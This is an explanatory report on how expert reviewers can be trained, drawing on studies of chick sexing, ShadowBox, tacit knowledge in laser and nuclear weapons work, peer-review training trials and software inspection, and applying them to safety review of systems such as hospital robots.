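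Most research on such training compares it with other kinds of training, which is an easier comparison. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) pooled studies of courses built on cognitive task analysis and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on such a course would do better than about 81% of people taught another way. The advantage varied widely with the interview method and the setting, and few studies reported enough numbers to include. Still, the result suggests that the nurses' course didn't succeed just by luck, and that interviewing experts before writing a course is usually worthwhile.

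### Matching an expert panel

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for earthquakes and terrorist attacks, which few of them would have faced. The method he developed in 2008 is now called ShadowBox. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one she ranks a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and writes down her reasons. She then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what they noticed that she had not. The experts record their rankings and reasons once, in advance, so hundreds of trainees can learn from them without taking up more of their time.

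Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire lieutenants, who all worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had been seeing the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who had not. He did not adjust for how well each group did at the start, so some of the gap may have existed before the training.

Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, did measure the starting point when they used the method to teach US Marines how to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. The 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers made the same first choice as the experts on 46% of decisions in the first scenario and 59% in the fourth. The 31 who did the same exercises without the answers ended at 44%. The gain, about one more match in every eight decisions, took three hours. The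 Marines who saw the answers all came from one base and the others came from two, but the researchers found no difference between the bases.

In a second trial, 30 young Army officers worked alone on tablets for an average of 47 minutes, and the group's score rose from 48% to 58%. Unlike the first trial, this one had no comparison group, and ten of the officers got worse.

The expert panel is the study's weak point. Klein and Borders started with eight experts but dropped five because their answers did not fit the approach the course was meant to teach, which was to try to gain civilians' trust. Those five had plenty of combat experience but little experience of working with civilians, which was a reason to exclude them. But the remaining three agreed with the trainers, and the Marines' scores measured how far they had come to agree with those three. The sex of a chick, by contrast, does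 not depend on Heimer Carlson's opinion. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how the Marines' scores translate into performance on the job.

### How much practice explains

An hour on Sherlock, unlike an hour at work, is the kind of practice that the psychologist Anders Ericsson thought most important. He called it deliberate practice, meaning practice designed to improve a particular skill, with immediate feedback and the chance to try again. In 1993 he and two colleagues reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised alone for more than 7,000 hours by age 18, compared with about 3,400 hours for students training to be music teachers.

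Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled 88 studies and found that practice explained much less of the variation in performance between people than many had believed. It accounted for 26% of the variation in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the hours they counted were not deliberate practice, because no teacher had set the tasks and nobody had corrected the results.

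The figure for the professions measures how much of the difference in performance between people is explained by practice, not how much a course would improve them all. If every trainee worked through the same forty safety cases, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if all of them had become far better reviewers. A low figure therefore doesn't mean that training safety reviewers would fail. The dispute does suggest that the same amount of practice won't make everyone an equally good reviewer.

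### Copying experts' mistakes

The trainers of chick sexers and technicians had favorable conditions. Some people were already good at the job, and people could check answers by cutting open a doubtful chick or testing a repaired network. Once the trainers had a stock of photographs or simulated faults, practice was easy to repeat. These conditions overlap with the ones that make an expert's intuition reliable, except that the trainers supplied the feedback instead of leaving trainees to get it on the job. Practice was also easy to repeat in the Marines' course, which had a panel, but trainees' answers could only be compared with the panel's.

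Trainees who learn from experts may also learn the experts' mistakes, and the chick-sexing study offers some evidence of this. Before the instructions, beginners and professionals tended to get different photographs wrong, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture was only 0.21. After the instructions, it was 0.82. All five professionals mistook one female for a male because the angle of the photograph made a hollow look like a bulge. Anyone applying the rule to that picture would probably make the same mistake.

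But the instructed beginners also scored higher than the professionals, perhaps partly because the professionals weren't used to working from photographs. The beginners may also have benefited from an effect Goldberg found with clinical psychologists, who were usually less accurate than formulas built from their own judgments. A rule taken from an expert leaves out the expert's lapses of attention, but it keeps any errors in the expert's method.

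So the worry is justified for mistakes that experts share, and those mistakes matter most in safety review. Suppose everyone on a panel believes that a long log of clean trials proves the hospital robot will stop for people. Trainees will score higher as they learn to trust the log, and nobody will think to ask whether the robot stops for a patient lying on the floor.

It helps if trainees can argue with the experts. ShadowBox includes a minority view where the panel can't agree. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for hospital doctors in Scotland, who watch short videos of an experienced doctor treating a patient and discuss each one in a small group. The teachers found it easier to criticise an expert on a screen than a colleague who had just performed in front of everyone. Most of the doctors liked the sessions, but the paper reports only what learners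 and teachers thought of them, not whether anyone's decisions improved.

Arguing about a case won't expose a mistake that nobody present recognises. Scoring trainees on cases with known flaws is a better protection. Trainees can still learn how to look for flaws from the experts' reasoning, but the known flaws, rather than the experts' verdict, determine the right answer.

### Which parts of safety review could work this way

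Checking that an argument follows is a lot like chick sexing. Beginners don't know where to look, but a teacher can tell them to ask, at each step, what else would have to be true for the claim above to hold. Teachers can invent dozens of small arguments with a missing premise and mark the answers the same day. Some types will be rare here too, such as circular arguments spread over eighty pages, but beginners could learn these from a collection of examples instead of waiting to come across one.

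Weighing the evidence is more like repairing electronics, at least where someone can check the facts. A trainer can secretly damage a sound test log, for example by changing the software version halfway through or deleting the runs that failed, and then see whether the trainee finds the damage. This method won't work for claims about extremely rare accidents.

The nurses are the closest model for teaching reviewers to notice what is missing. An interviewer could ask experienced reviewers of hospital equipment what they expect to find in a case and what has surprised them, and a beginner who read the results would think of fire doors much sooner. These interviews would be harder to do well, because a reviewer who felt uneasy about a case often never finds out whether the suspicion was right, whereas the nurses found out within days from the baby's diagnosis.

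ShadowBox in its usual form would also be a poor way to practise this task. Its trainees rank options that someone has already written, which Klein and Borders list among its limitations because the options act as strong prompts. If one option is "ask what happens when the robot blocks a fire door", the trainee no longer has to think of it. She would need to write her own answers instead, and somebody would have to mark them. With a new kind of system, there may also be no experts to interview, since no one has spent 50 years looking at it.

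Deciding whether to accept the system most resembles the Marines' exercise. An organisation could train its reviewers to match a respected panel, and developers might welcome getting the same decision from any reviewer. But if the panel is too lenient, the course will make every reviewer too lenient, and their rising scores will look like progress.

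## Laser builders and nuclear weapon designers: skill passed from person to person

The nurses' course, the chick sexers' page of instructions and the Marines' exercises all depended on someone recording what experts knew. Some skills have been hard to put into words or pictures, so people have had to learn them by spending time with someone who already had them. Two well-studied examples come from physics.

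### A laser nobody could build from the instructions

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked with gas at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into a spark. The parts were not expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to build TEA lasers. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Many failed after a visit and had to go back. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

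In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what a visitor learned. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not where to put it. Because the capacitor is big and heavy, anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead would then be too long, and its inductance, which slows changes in the current, would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor raised on a metal frame, close to the electrode.

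Some of the difficulty came from rivalry. Physicists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, and a visitor who didn't know that the capacitor's position mattered wouldn't ask about it. But complete openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

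Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument, because the field was new and the skill was easy to observe. Other physicists later published much more detailed instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers. Even then, a laboratory using them began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. People could write down more as they learned what mattered, but they first learned it by building lasers.

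### Grease and patience

A similar problem held up physicists trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings once set vibrating. They express this as a quality factor, or Q, which is higher the longer the crystal rings. A team in Moscow reported values of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years nobody in the West measured a Q above about 50 million. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes how physicists at Glasgow University finally did.

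The Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. In June 1999, after another week's work with Checkhov, the Glasgow team measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had clearly passed from one group to the other.

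The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any friction between them drains the crystal's energy and lowers the reading. Checkhov used fine silk, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The thread stuck if it had too little grease, and the crystal wobbled if it had too much. A Glasgow physicist learned to judge the amount from the band of grease left on the crystal, but couldn't say exactly how much was right.

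The Glasgow group thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a reading if they got the same number several times in a morning. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed a reading. Collins suggests scientists should publish how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persist. Teachers of safety review could easily do the same. A beginner who has read a case for a day and found nothing may decide it is sound. If she knows that an experienced reviewer needed two weeks to find the flaw in a similar case, she will probably keep reading.

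### How much could be written down

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has put it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten because people keep it secret or don't realise that someone else lacks it. The position of the capacitor is an example. Similarly, a veteran reviewer might know that one supplier's test logs always leave out the runs that staff abandoned halfway. She could easily write that down if it occurred to her that her trainee didn't know.

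Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. A physicist can write out the mechanics of riding a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride by reading them. A reviewer watching a brake test might hear that the brake is worn. An engineer could describe the sound precisely, but a trainee would still have to practise listening for it. Reviewers probably have little knowledge of this kind, since they spend most of their time reading.

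Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins describes individuals as parasites feeding on society's knowledge. What counts as a "major" flaw in a safety case is an example. An organisation can publish its past decisions, but someone still has to judge whether the next case is like them, and a rule for doing that would need interpreting too. Collins thinks nobody knows how to put this kind of knowledge fully into words. If he is right, guidance documents will help least with deciding whether to accept a system, which is also the task with the worst feedback.

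It is hard to tell in advance which kind of tacit knowledge a skill involves. Chick sexing looked somatic until Biederman asked Carlson to draw circles on photographs, and much of the skill then fit on a page. So it makes sense to try writing a skill down before concluding that it can't be written down.

### Talking like an expert

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. Collins acquired it by spending decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins's.

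Fluency might seem to be all that a safety reviewer needs, since she has to judge an argument about a robot, not build the robot. It would let her follow what the engineers say, ask what happened to the abandoned runs and recognise an evasive answer. Collins found that people who "had all the particulars" of the TEA laser but had never built one could not teach others to build it. But someone who can't teach a skill may still be able to judge the results.

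However, the test measured whether Collins talked like a physicist, which is a form of agreement with a panel. A fluent reviewer learns the worries that engineers discuss and may miss others. When one laboratory got its laser working, a builder from the original Canadian team saw that its success depended on the inductance of a transformer. People thought at the time that the inductance didn't matter, and an outsider who had learned everything from conversation would probably have said the same. The builder noticed it only because of his previous experience.

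Fluency is therefore probably enough for checking the argument and for much of the weighing of evidence. To find what is missing, a review team needs at least one person who has worked with the equipment or on the ward, though that person need not lead the review. Fluency is also not a quick substitute for experience. It takes a long time to acquire, and a reviewer of hospital robots needs it in both engineering and nursing.

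### Weapon designers and their judgment

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed more than 40 current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. These people's judgment mattered far more than that of the laser builders. The paper is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

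By the late 1980s the designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines. But they said the programs left out major pieces of physics, and they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust and how a weapon would behave when cold or old. Some of this work was much like safety review. When a part got scratched during manufacture, the factory sent a report and a designer decided whether the scratch mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

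A new nuclear weapon designer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put all this knowledge in a classified textbook, but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Younger designers learned by working with senior ones, who checked their simulations and their interpretations of test results.

The designers had a motive for saying this, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and could argue that judgment would decay without tests. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that staff who supported a ban didn't deny the importance of tacit knowledge either.

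The history of other countries' weapons is harder to interpret. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years to build their own, slightly longer than the original project. They spent much of that time building an industry to supply the materials. Britain, which had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, took about five years. This history is consistent with written knowledge not being enough, but it doesn't show how much time an experienced teacher saves.

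The designers' fears also had a precedent. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust the computer programs more. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

Testing stopped again in September 1992. The following year, Los Alamos asked 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One said the scary part was that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". He worried more that the laboratory would have confident designers who were wrong than that it would run out of designers.

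### Training people who would never see a test

The laboratories tried to save what the older designers knew. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes archives, new courses and videotaped discussions among veterans. She doubted that the archives would achieve much, because a document that made sense to people preparing a test may mean little to someone who has never seen a test. She watched a retired expert, who told her "This is all in my head," add notes to data from a 1980s test explaining what could have distorted the readings.

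In 1996 Los Alamos set up its main course, the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS). Laird (2025) reports in *Learning the business* that the course now takes 10 to 15 students for three years, for up to 20 hours a week. They learn to estimate an answer before running a simulation and to question the result afterwards, a sensible response to what went wrong after 1958. In the last year each student writes a thesis on a problem that a weapon has or might develop, and defends it before a panel that can fail them.

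Veterans did much of the early teaching, and mixed the physics with stories of failed designs. One of them, a former head of weapons design, was also writing a basic textbook for the course, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. The book may have left out whatever defeated his colleague, but evidently some of the knowledge could be written down. Until recently, Los Alamos National Laboratory taught almost all its weapons courses face to face. It has begun trying online teaching, including for TITANS.

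Students also need a way to test their judgment. The laboratories built machines for studying parts of the process, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that compresses small fuel capsules until they undergo fusion. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who has studied Livermore since 1987, describes this as a new form of apprenticeship.

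Nobody outside the laboratories can easily tell how well it works. Livermore's designers told Gusterson they were very confident in the weapons, partly because experiments matched the simulation programs and partly because the designers agreed with each other, which is a weaker reason. A senior designer had warned him in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a simulation program was like a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgment is excellent.

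The giant laser let the designers test their predictions, which proved wrong. According to a 2012 government report, its shots were producing less energy than the programs predicted. The laser's former director had expected that by the end of that year a capsule would release more energy than the laser put in, but this didn't happen until December 2022. These results are valuable feedback on the physics, but they can't show whether someone is right about a scratched part in a thirty-year-old warhead. There seems to be no public comparison of TITANS graduates with designers who learned from explosions.

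Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, wanted to rely less on expert judgment. He proposed that the laboratories replace old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, instead of modifying them and asking experts whether the changes mattered. A hospital could similarly choose a robot with a long record and refuse any alterations. This reduces the need for judgment but doesn't remove it, because suppliers close and materials change, and someone has to decide whether the new copy is close enough to the old one.

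### What a master provides

The physicists and weapon designers got five things from the people who taught them, and a trainee reviewer would need the same five.

| What the master provides | Example from the laboratories | What a trainee reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | A Los Alamos mentor started a visiting student on calculations that fitted on the back of an envelope | Short cases with obvious gaps, then longer ones with gaps that are hard to see |
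| Demonstration | Checkhov set up the crystal while the Glasgow group watched | A chance to watch someone review a case from beginning to end |
| Correction | Senior designers checked younger designers' simulations | Someone to tell her the same day that she missed the fire door |
| Standards | Checkhov kept adjusting the thread long after Glasgow would have stopped | A sense of how long to keep looking and which doubts to drop |
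| Certification | A panel passes or fails each TITANS thesis | Someone to decide when she may review a case alone |

A human master doesn't have to supply all of these. The Sherlock computer tutor chose tasks for Air Force technicians and corrected their work, and a video can show how a task is done. Standards are harder to learn from a machine or a manual because they are largely collective knowledge.

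Certification of weapon designers used to depend on more than the master's opinion. A designer at Los Alamos told the anthropologist that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, whereas weapon designers had relied on nuclear tests. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements? Before 1992, an apprentice could see from a test that a senior designer was wrong. Safety reviewers have seldom had a comparable test, so their apprentices depend heavily on the master being right.

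### Making the reasoning visible

Safety review is also harder to demonstrate than laboratory work. The Glasgow physicists could see Checkhov grease a thread, but someone watching an experienced reviewer mostly sees a person reading. The education researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman addressed this problem in 1989 with a method called cognitive apprenticeship. They wanted teachers of reading, writing and mathematics to make their thinking as visible as a tailor's sewing.

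The teacher first does the task while thinking aloud. The students then try it while the teacher coaches them and gives them aids, such as a list of prompts, which she gradually takes away. They explain their own reasoning, compare it with the teacher's and eventually choose their own problems.

One of their examples was a reading course in which children took turns playing the teacher, asking questions about a passage, summarising it and predicting what came next. In a small pilot study, poor readers' scores on comprehension questions rose from 15% to 85% after about 20 sessions. Another was the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who invited students to bring him problems he hadn't seen, so that they could watch him get stuck and recover, which a prepared solution would have hidden.

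A teacher of safety review could do the same with an unfamiliar case. She would say what she expects to find before she turns the page, why she is going back to the test log, and when she decides a worry isn't worth pursuing. If she already knew where the flaw was, she would go straight to it, and the trainee wouldn't see her make and correct mistakes along the way. The trainee would then review the next section aloud, at first with a prompt such as "Who was not in these trials?" and later without one.

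A reviewer who thinks aloud can bring out relational knowledge, because the trainee can interrupt and ask about anything puzzling. But the reviewer can say only what she is aware of thinking, and talking may change how she works. Interviews about past incidents, of the kind used in cognitive task analysis, can recover some of what she leaves out.

### Habits that nobody has tested

An apprentice can't easily tell which of the master's habits matter. Collins describes visitors picking up a useful habit without either side noticing, and they could pick up a useless or harmful one in the same way. A careful apprentice to the physician who spread typhoid by feeling his patients' tongues would have learned to do the same.

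Something similar happened with the TEA laser, when one source laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with a file and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

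The banister rail was a conclusive test because anyone could see the laser working. If a senior reviewer always asks for 2,000 trial runs and never asks who took part in them, her apprentice will do the same, and so will the apprentice's apprentice. Over time, the age of the practice will come to look like evidence for it.

Personal contact also creates trust, which can be a danger for reviewers. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results, though they had not seen a high reading. When they then failed for three weeks with a crystal Checkhov had left them, he told them it wasn't as good as he had said. They believed him, and he turned out to be right. But a reviewer who trusted a developer in this way might accept a similar explanation for a failed brake test, and a trainee might never question a likeable teacher.

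An organisation can reduce the risk by having each trainee work under two reviewers who learned the job in different places. When the reviewers' habits differ, the trainee has reason to ask both why. If neither has a good answer, the organisation can test both habits on cases with known flaws. But in a field as new as frontier AI, there may be no experienced reviewers to compare.

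## Journal referees and software inspectors: teaching people to find flaws

Medical journals have already tested their referees on documents with known flaws. Referees are researchers who read another researcher's paper before publication and advise the editor whether to accept it. Their job is a lot like safety review because they read a long argument by people who want it accepted, look for reasons to doubt it, and rarely learn whether their advice was right. Software companies have run similar tests on the people who inspect their documents and code.

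### The BMJ trial

The largest trial of referee training took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited about 600 of the journal's referees and sent them three papers, several months apart. Each paper described a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the treatments or ways of working being compared. All three had already been published, so the researchers disguised them. They also added nine major and five minor errors to each, such as a biased way of assigning people to groups.

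Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* that, before any training, the referees found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors. One randomly chosen group then spent a day at a workshop, where editors explained what they wanted from a review and taught ways to appraise a randomised trial. Another group worked through similar material at home, and the rest got no training. The referees received the second paper two or three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

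| Group | Major errors found in the second paper (out of 9) | Major errors found in the third paper (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained referees found almost one more error on average than untrained referees, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. On the third paper, the gap was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each referee had done at the start.

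Both trained groups found more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the gap narrowed because the untrained referees improved more. They may have learned from practice, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier to find. The narrower gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the training had worn off. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which pools ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors for trained referees and 2.7 for untrained ones, which match the results for the third paper. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.20 to 0.90. So a small benefit probably did last, about half an error out of nine. Some of it may reflect who stayed in the trial, because the referees who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it.

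Training also changed the referees' verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third, 91% of the self-taught group did, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer, because the researchers had made all three papers too flawed to publish. But the trial included no sound paper, so it can't show whether training made referees better judges or only harsher ones. A similar test for safety reviewers would need some good cases, or a reviewer could get every verdict right by rejecting everything.

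The referees were best at spotting the biased assignment, which more than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed. They were worse at spotting errors about the study's context. Some may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. That does little harm when the journal will reject the paper anyway. But if a safety reviewer stops after finding three of nine flaws, the developer will fix those three, and the next version will still have the other six and may look much more convincing.

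### Years of refereeing

A day's teaching seems to do little, and years of refereeing may not help either. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch studied 14 years of editors' ratings at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, covering nearly 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 referees. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) reports that 92% of the referees got worse. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) describes a slow decline, averaging 0.04 points a year on a five-point scale. At that rate, a typical referee would take 12.5 years to lose the half point that matters to an editor.

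This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. The editors rated how useful a review was, and one reader of Davis's article objected that a brilliant senior researcher who correctly dismisses a paper in a sentence would get a bad score. Callaham thought the main cause was motivation. He told Retraction Watch's readers that he still reviewed occasionally but was no longer willing to explain all his concerns in as much detail. Experienced referees may therefore notice as many flaws as before but write fewer of them down. The study is still evidence against the idea that referees improve with practice, at least when they get no feedback, which Callaham and McCulloch point out is typical.

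A referee's CV doesn't reliably predict the quality of their reviews either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 referees at the same journal and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Academic rank, research grants and formal training in appraising evidence did not predict better reviews. Referees at university-run hospitals and those on editorial boards did somewhat better. But a formula using all this information would have picked the acceptable review from a pair, one acceptable and one not, only about 52% of the time. The journal had already stopped using referees who regularly did badly, which makes the rest harder to tell apart. Still, an organisation that chooses safety reviewers by their CVs should probably check their work as well.

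### Mentors and a longer course

Apprenticeship seems better suited to this kind of skill than a workshop, and the *Annals* tried a version of it. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) reports a trial that randomly assigned some new referees to work with a mentor on their first three papers. The mentors were volunteers from the top 5% of the journal's referees. Each pair reviewed the same paper, and the newcomer was supposed to discuss it with the mentor by phone or email. The reviews of the 24 mentored referees averaged 3.5 out of 5, and those of the 22 without mentors averaged 3.4.

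With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6, so the trial can't rule out a benefit that editors would notice. The mentoring was also limited. Newcomers contacted their mentors fewer than three times on average, the mentors had no training in mentoring, and nobody checked what they talked about. The new referees mostly got comments on a review they had already written, whereas the physicists who learned from Checkhov watched him work for days and tried to match his standards.

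Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, sent 78 trainee neurologists in the United States up to five papers, each with ten planted errors, and gave half the trainees a mentor. The mentored trainees' final reviews were not clearly better than the others', and both groups did worse on a statistics test at the end than at the beginning. Even so, the mentored trainees rated the programme higher for improving their understanding of research methods. Many trainees dropped out, so the comparison of skill is shaky, but the results suggest that trainers shouldn't rely on asking people whether a course worked. In the BMJ trial, too, about four in five of the trained referees expected their reviews to improve.

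A newer course is longer and much closer to an apprenticeship. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) taught doctoral students in Berlin for about 18 weeks and reported the results in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*. The students had 12 hours of lectures, including a live demonstration of how to draft a review. They then spent 12 hours in groups of four or five, each with an experienced editor, reviewing papers that the *BMJ* was considering. Each student wrote a review alone before the course and another after it, and two of the journal's editors rated them without knowing which was which. The average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Of the 78 students, 46 improved and 14 got worse.

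The study had no comparison group, and scores can rise without a course. In the earlier *BMJ* trial, the untrained referees gained 0.17 points between the second and third papers on a closely related scale, about half as much as the Berlin students gained. But students who had refereed more papers before the course did not start with higher scores, so a few months of ordinary practice probably wouldn't have raised scores much. After the course, 6% of the students received the top mark, compared with 30% of the *BMJ*'s own referees, whom the journal presumably chose partly for their skill.

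Cochrane concludes from its ten trials that training referees may bring little or no improvement. All ten predate the results of the Berlin course. Cochrane has low confidence in most of the evidence. The trials were mostly small, and it is unclear whether their ratings of review quality measure the right thing. Cochrane's estimate of how training affects error detection comes only from the *BMJ* trial.

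### Giving beginners a narrower job

Training looks much more effective when the task is narrower. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers using* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 people who had never refereed a randomised trial. They practised online on extracts from published papers and received an explanation after each answer. Each then used an online checklist to check one paper for missing information, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments or what harms had occurred. They also checked whether the paper's main outcome matched the one the researchers had registered in advance.

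| | Beginners with training and a checklist | The journals' usual referees |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items caught | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Changed main outcomes caught | 61% | 11% |

The comparison favors the beginners, because the usual referees had many other things to do and may have noticed gaps that they didn't think worth mentioning. It also can't separate the effect of the training from that of the checklist. But it shows that people with almost no experience can do this part of a referee's job if someone tells them exactly what to look for. Chauvin and colleagues suggest giving such checks to junior people so that senior referees can concentrate on what needs their expertise. A junior safety reviewer could similarly check whether every test log covers the current software version and accounts for abandoned runs. Dealing with the false alarms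 would take the senior reviewer some time, but that may be worthwhile if she would otherwise have skipped the checks.

Some refereeing takes more judgment than looking for missing information. da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of*, taught four doctoral students of physical therapy to judge whether flaws in a trial's design could have biased its results. Two students, chosen at random, heard an hour-long lecture and received some optional reading. The other two heard the same lecture, then learned detailed rules for each judgment, practised on ten papers and discussed their answers with an expert. Their training took about eight hours. All four then assessed 56 trials of treatments for knee pain.

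The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two students with eight hours of training scored between 0.93 and 1 for agreement with each other, depending on the type of bias, while the other pair scored between 0 and 0.38. The longer training also brought students into closer agreement with two experienced assessors on every type of bias, though only two of the improvements were clearly more than chance.

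This was only a pilot, with two students in each group. The two intensively trained students agreed perfectly with each other about whether the people who measured a trial's results knew which treatment each patient had received, but their agreement with the experts was only 0.41. An organisation that tested its reviewers only by comparing them with each other would have missed this gap.

### Reading as someone who will use the document

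Software inspectors look for mistakes in documents, such as lists of what a program should do, before anyone builds on them. In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads as a particular user of the document and does some of that person's work. One might read as a tester and write tests for the finished software, another might read as a developer and sketch a design, and a third might describe how a customer would use the program. This exposes gaps, because it is hard to write a test for a requirement when the expected result is missing.

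Victor Basili and colleagues tried perspective-based reading with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers read some documents in their usual way and others from an assigned perspective. *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Lanubile, 1996) reports that teams using the technique covered the documents significantly better than teams that didn't.

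Later results were mixed. In three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, teams that read from different perspectives found more defects in code than teams that used checklists, with less effort per defect. But a Swedish replication found no significant difference between the defects found from the three perspectives, so combining them may add little. If so, the technique may help mainly by making each reader do something with the document, rather than by leading readers to notice different things.

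Either way, the technique would be easy to try on safety cases. One reviewer could read the hospital robot's case as a night nurse and plan a shift around it. Another could read it as the hospital's fire officer and write an evacuation plan, and would probably consider the fire door within minutes. The technique gives reviewers a reason to look for what is missing, the task checklists help with least. But a reviewer can plan a realistic night shift only if she knows what happens on one.

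Experience predicts little in software inspection either. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, gave more than 70 professionals at Microsoft a requirements document to inspect. Neither industry experience nor an advanced degree significantly affected how many defects they found. People with degrees in subjects unrelated to computing found more than computer scientists did.

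### Tests on safety arguments

Researchers have done much less to test people who review safety cases. William Greenwell and colleagues made a start with *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), which lists fallacies for safety professionals who may have no training in logic. They drew the list from bad reasoning in real safety cases and a survey of fallacies in arguments generally. It includes circular arguments, appeals to common practice and unrepresentative samples, the last of which is the flaw in the hospital robot's trials.

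A trainer can teach the list and use it to choose errors to plant. Finding out whether reviewers who study it find more flaws would take something like the BMJ trial. Such trials are hard to find for safety cases, so most claims about training safety reviewers rest on other kinds of document.

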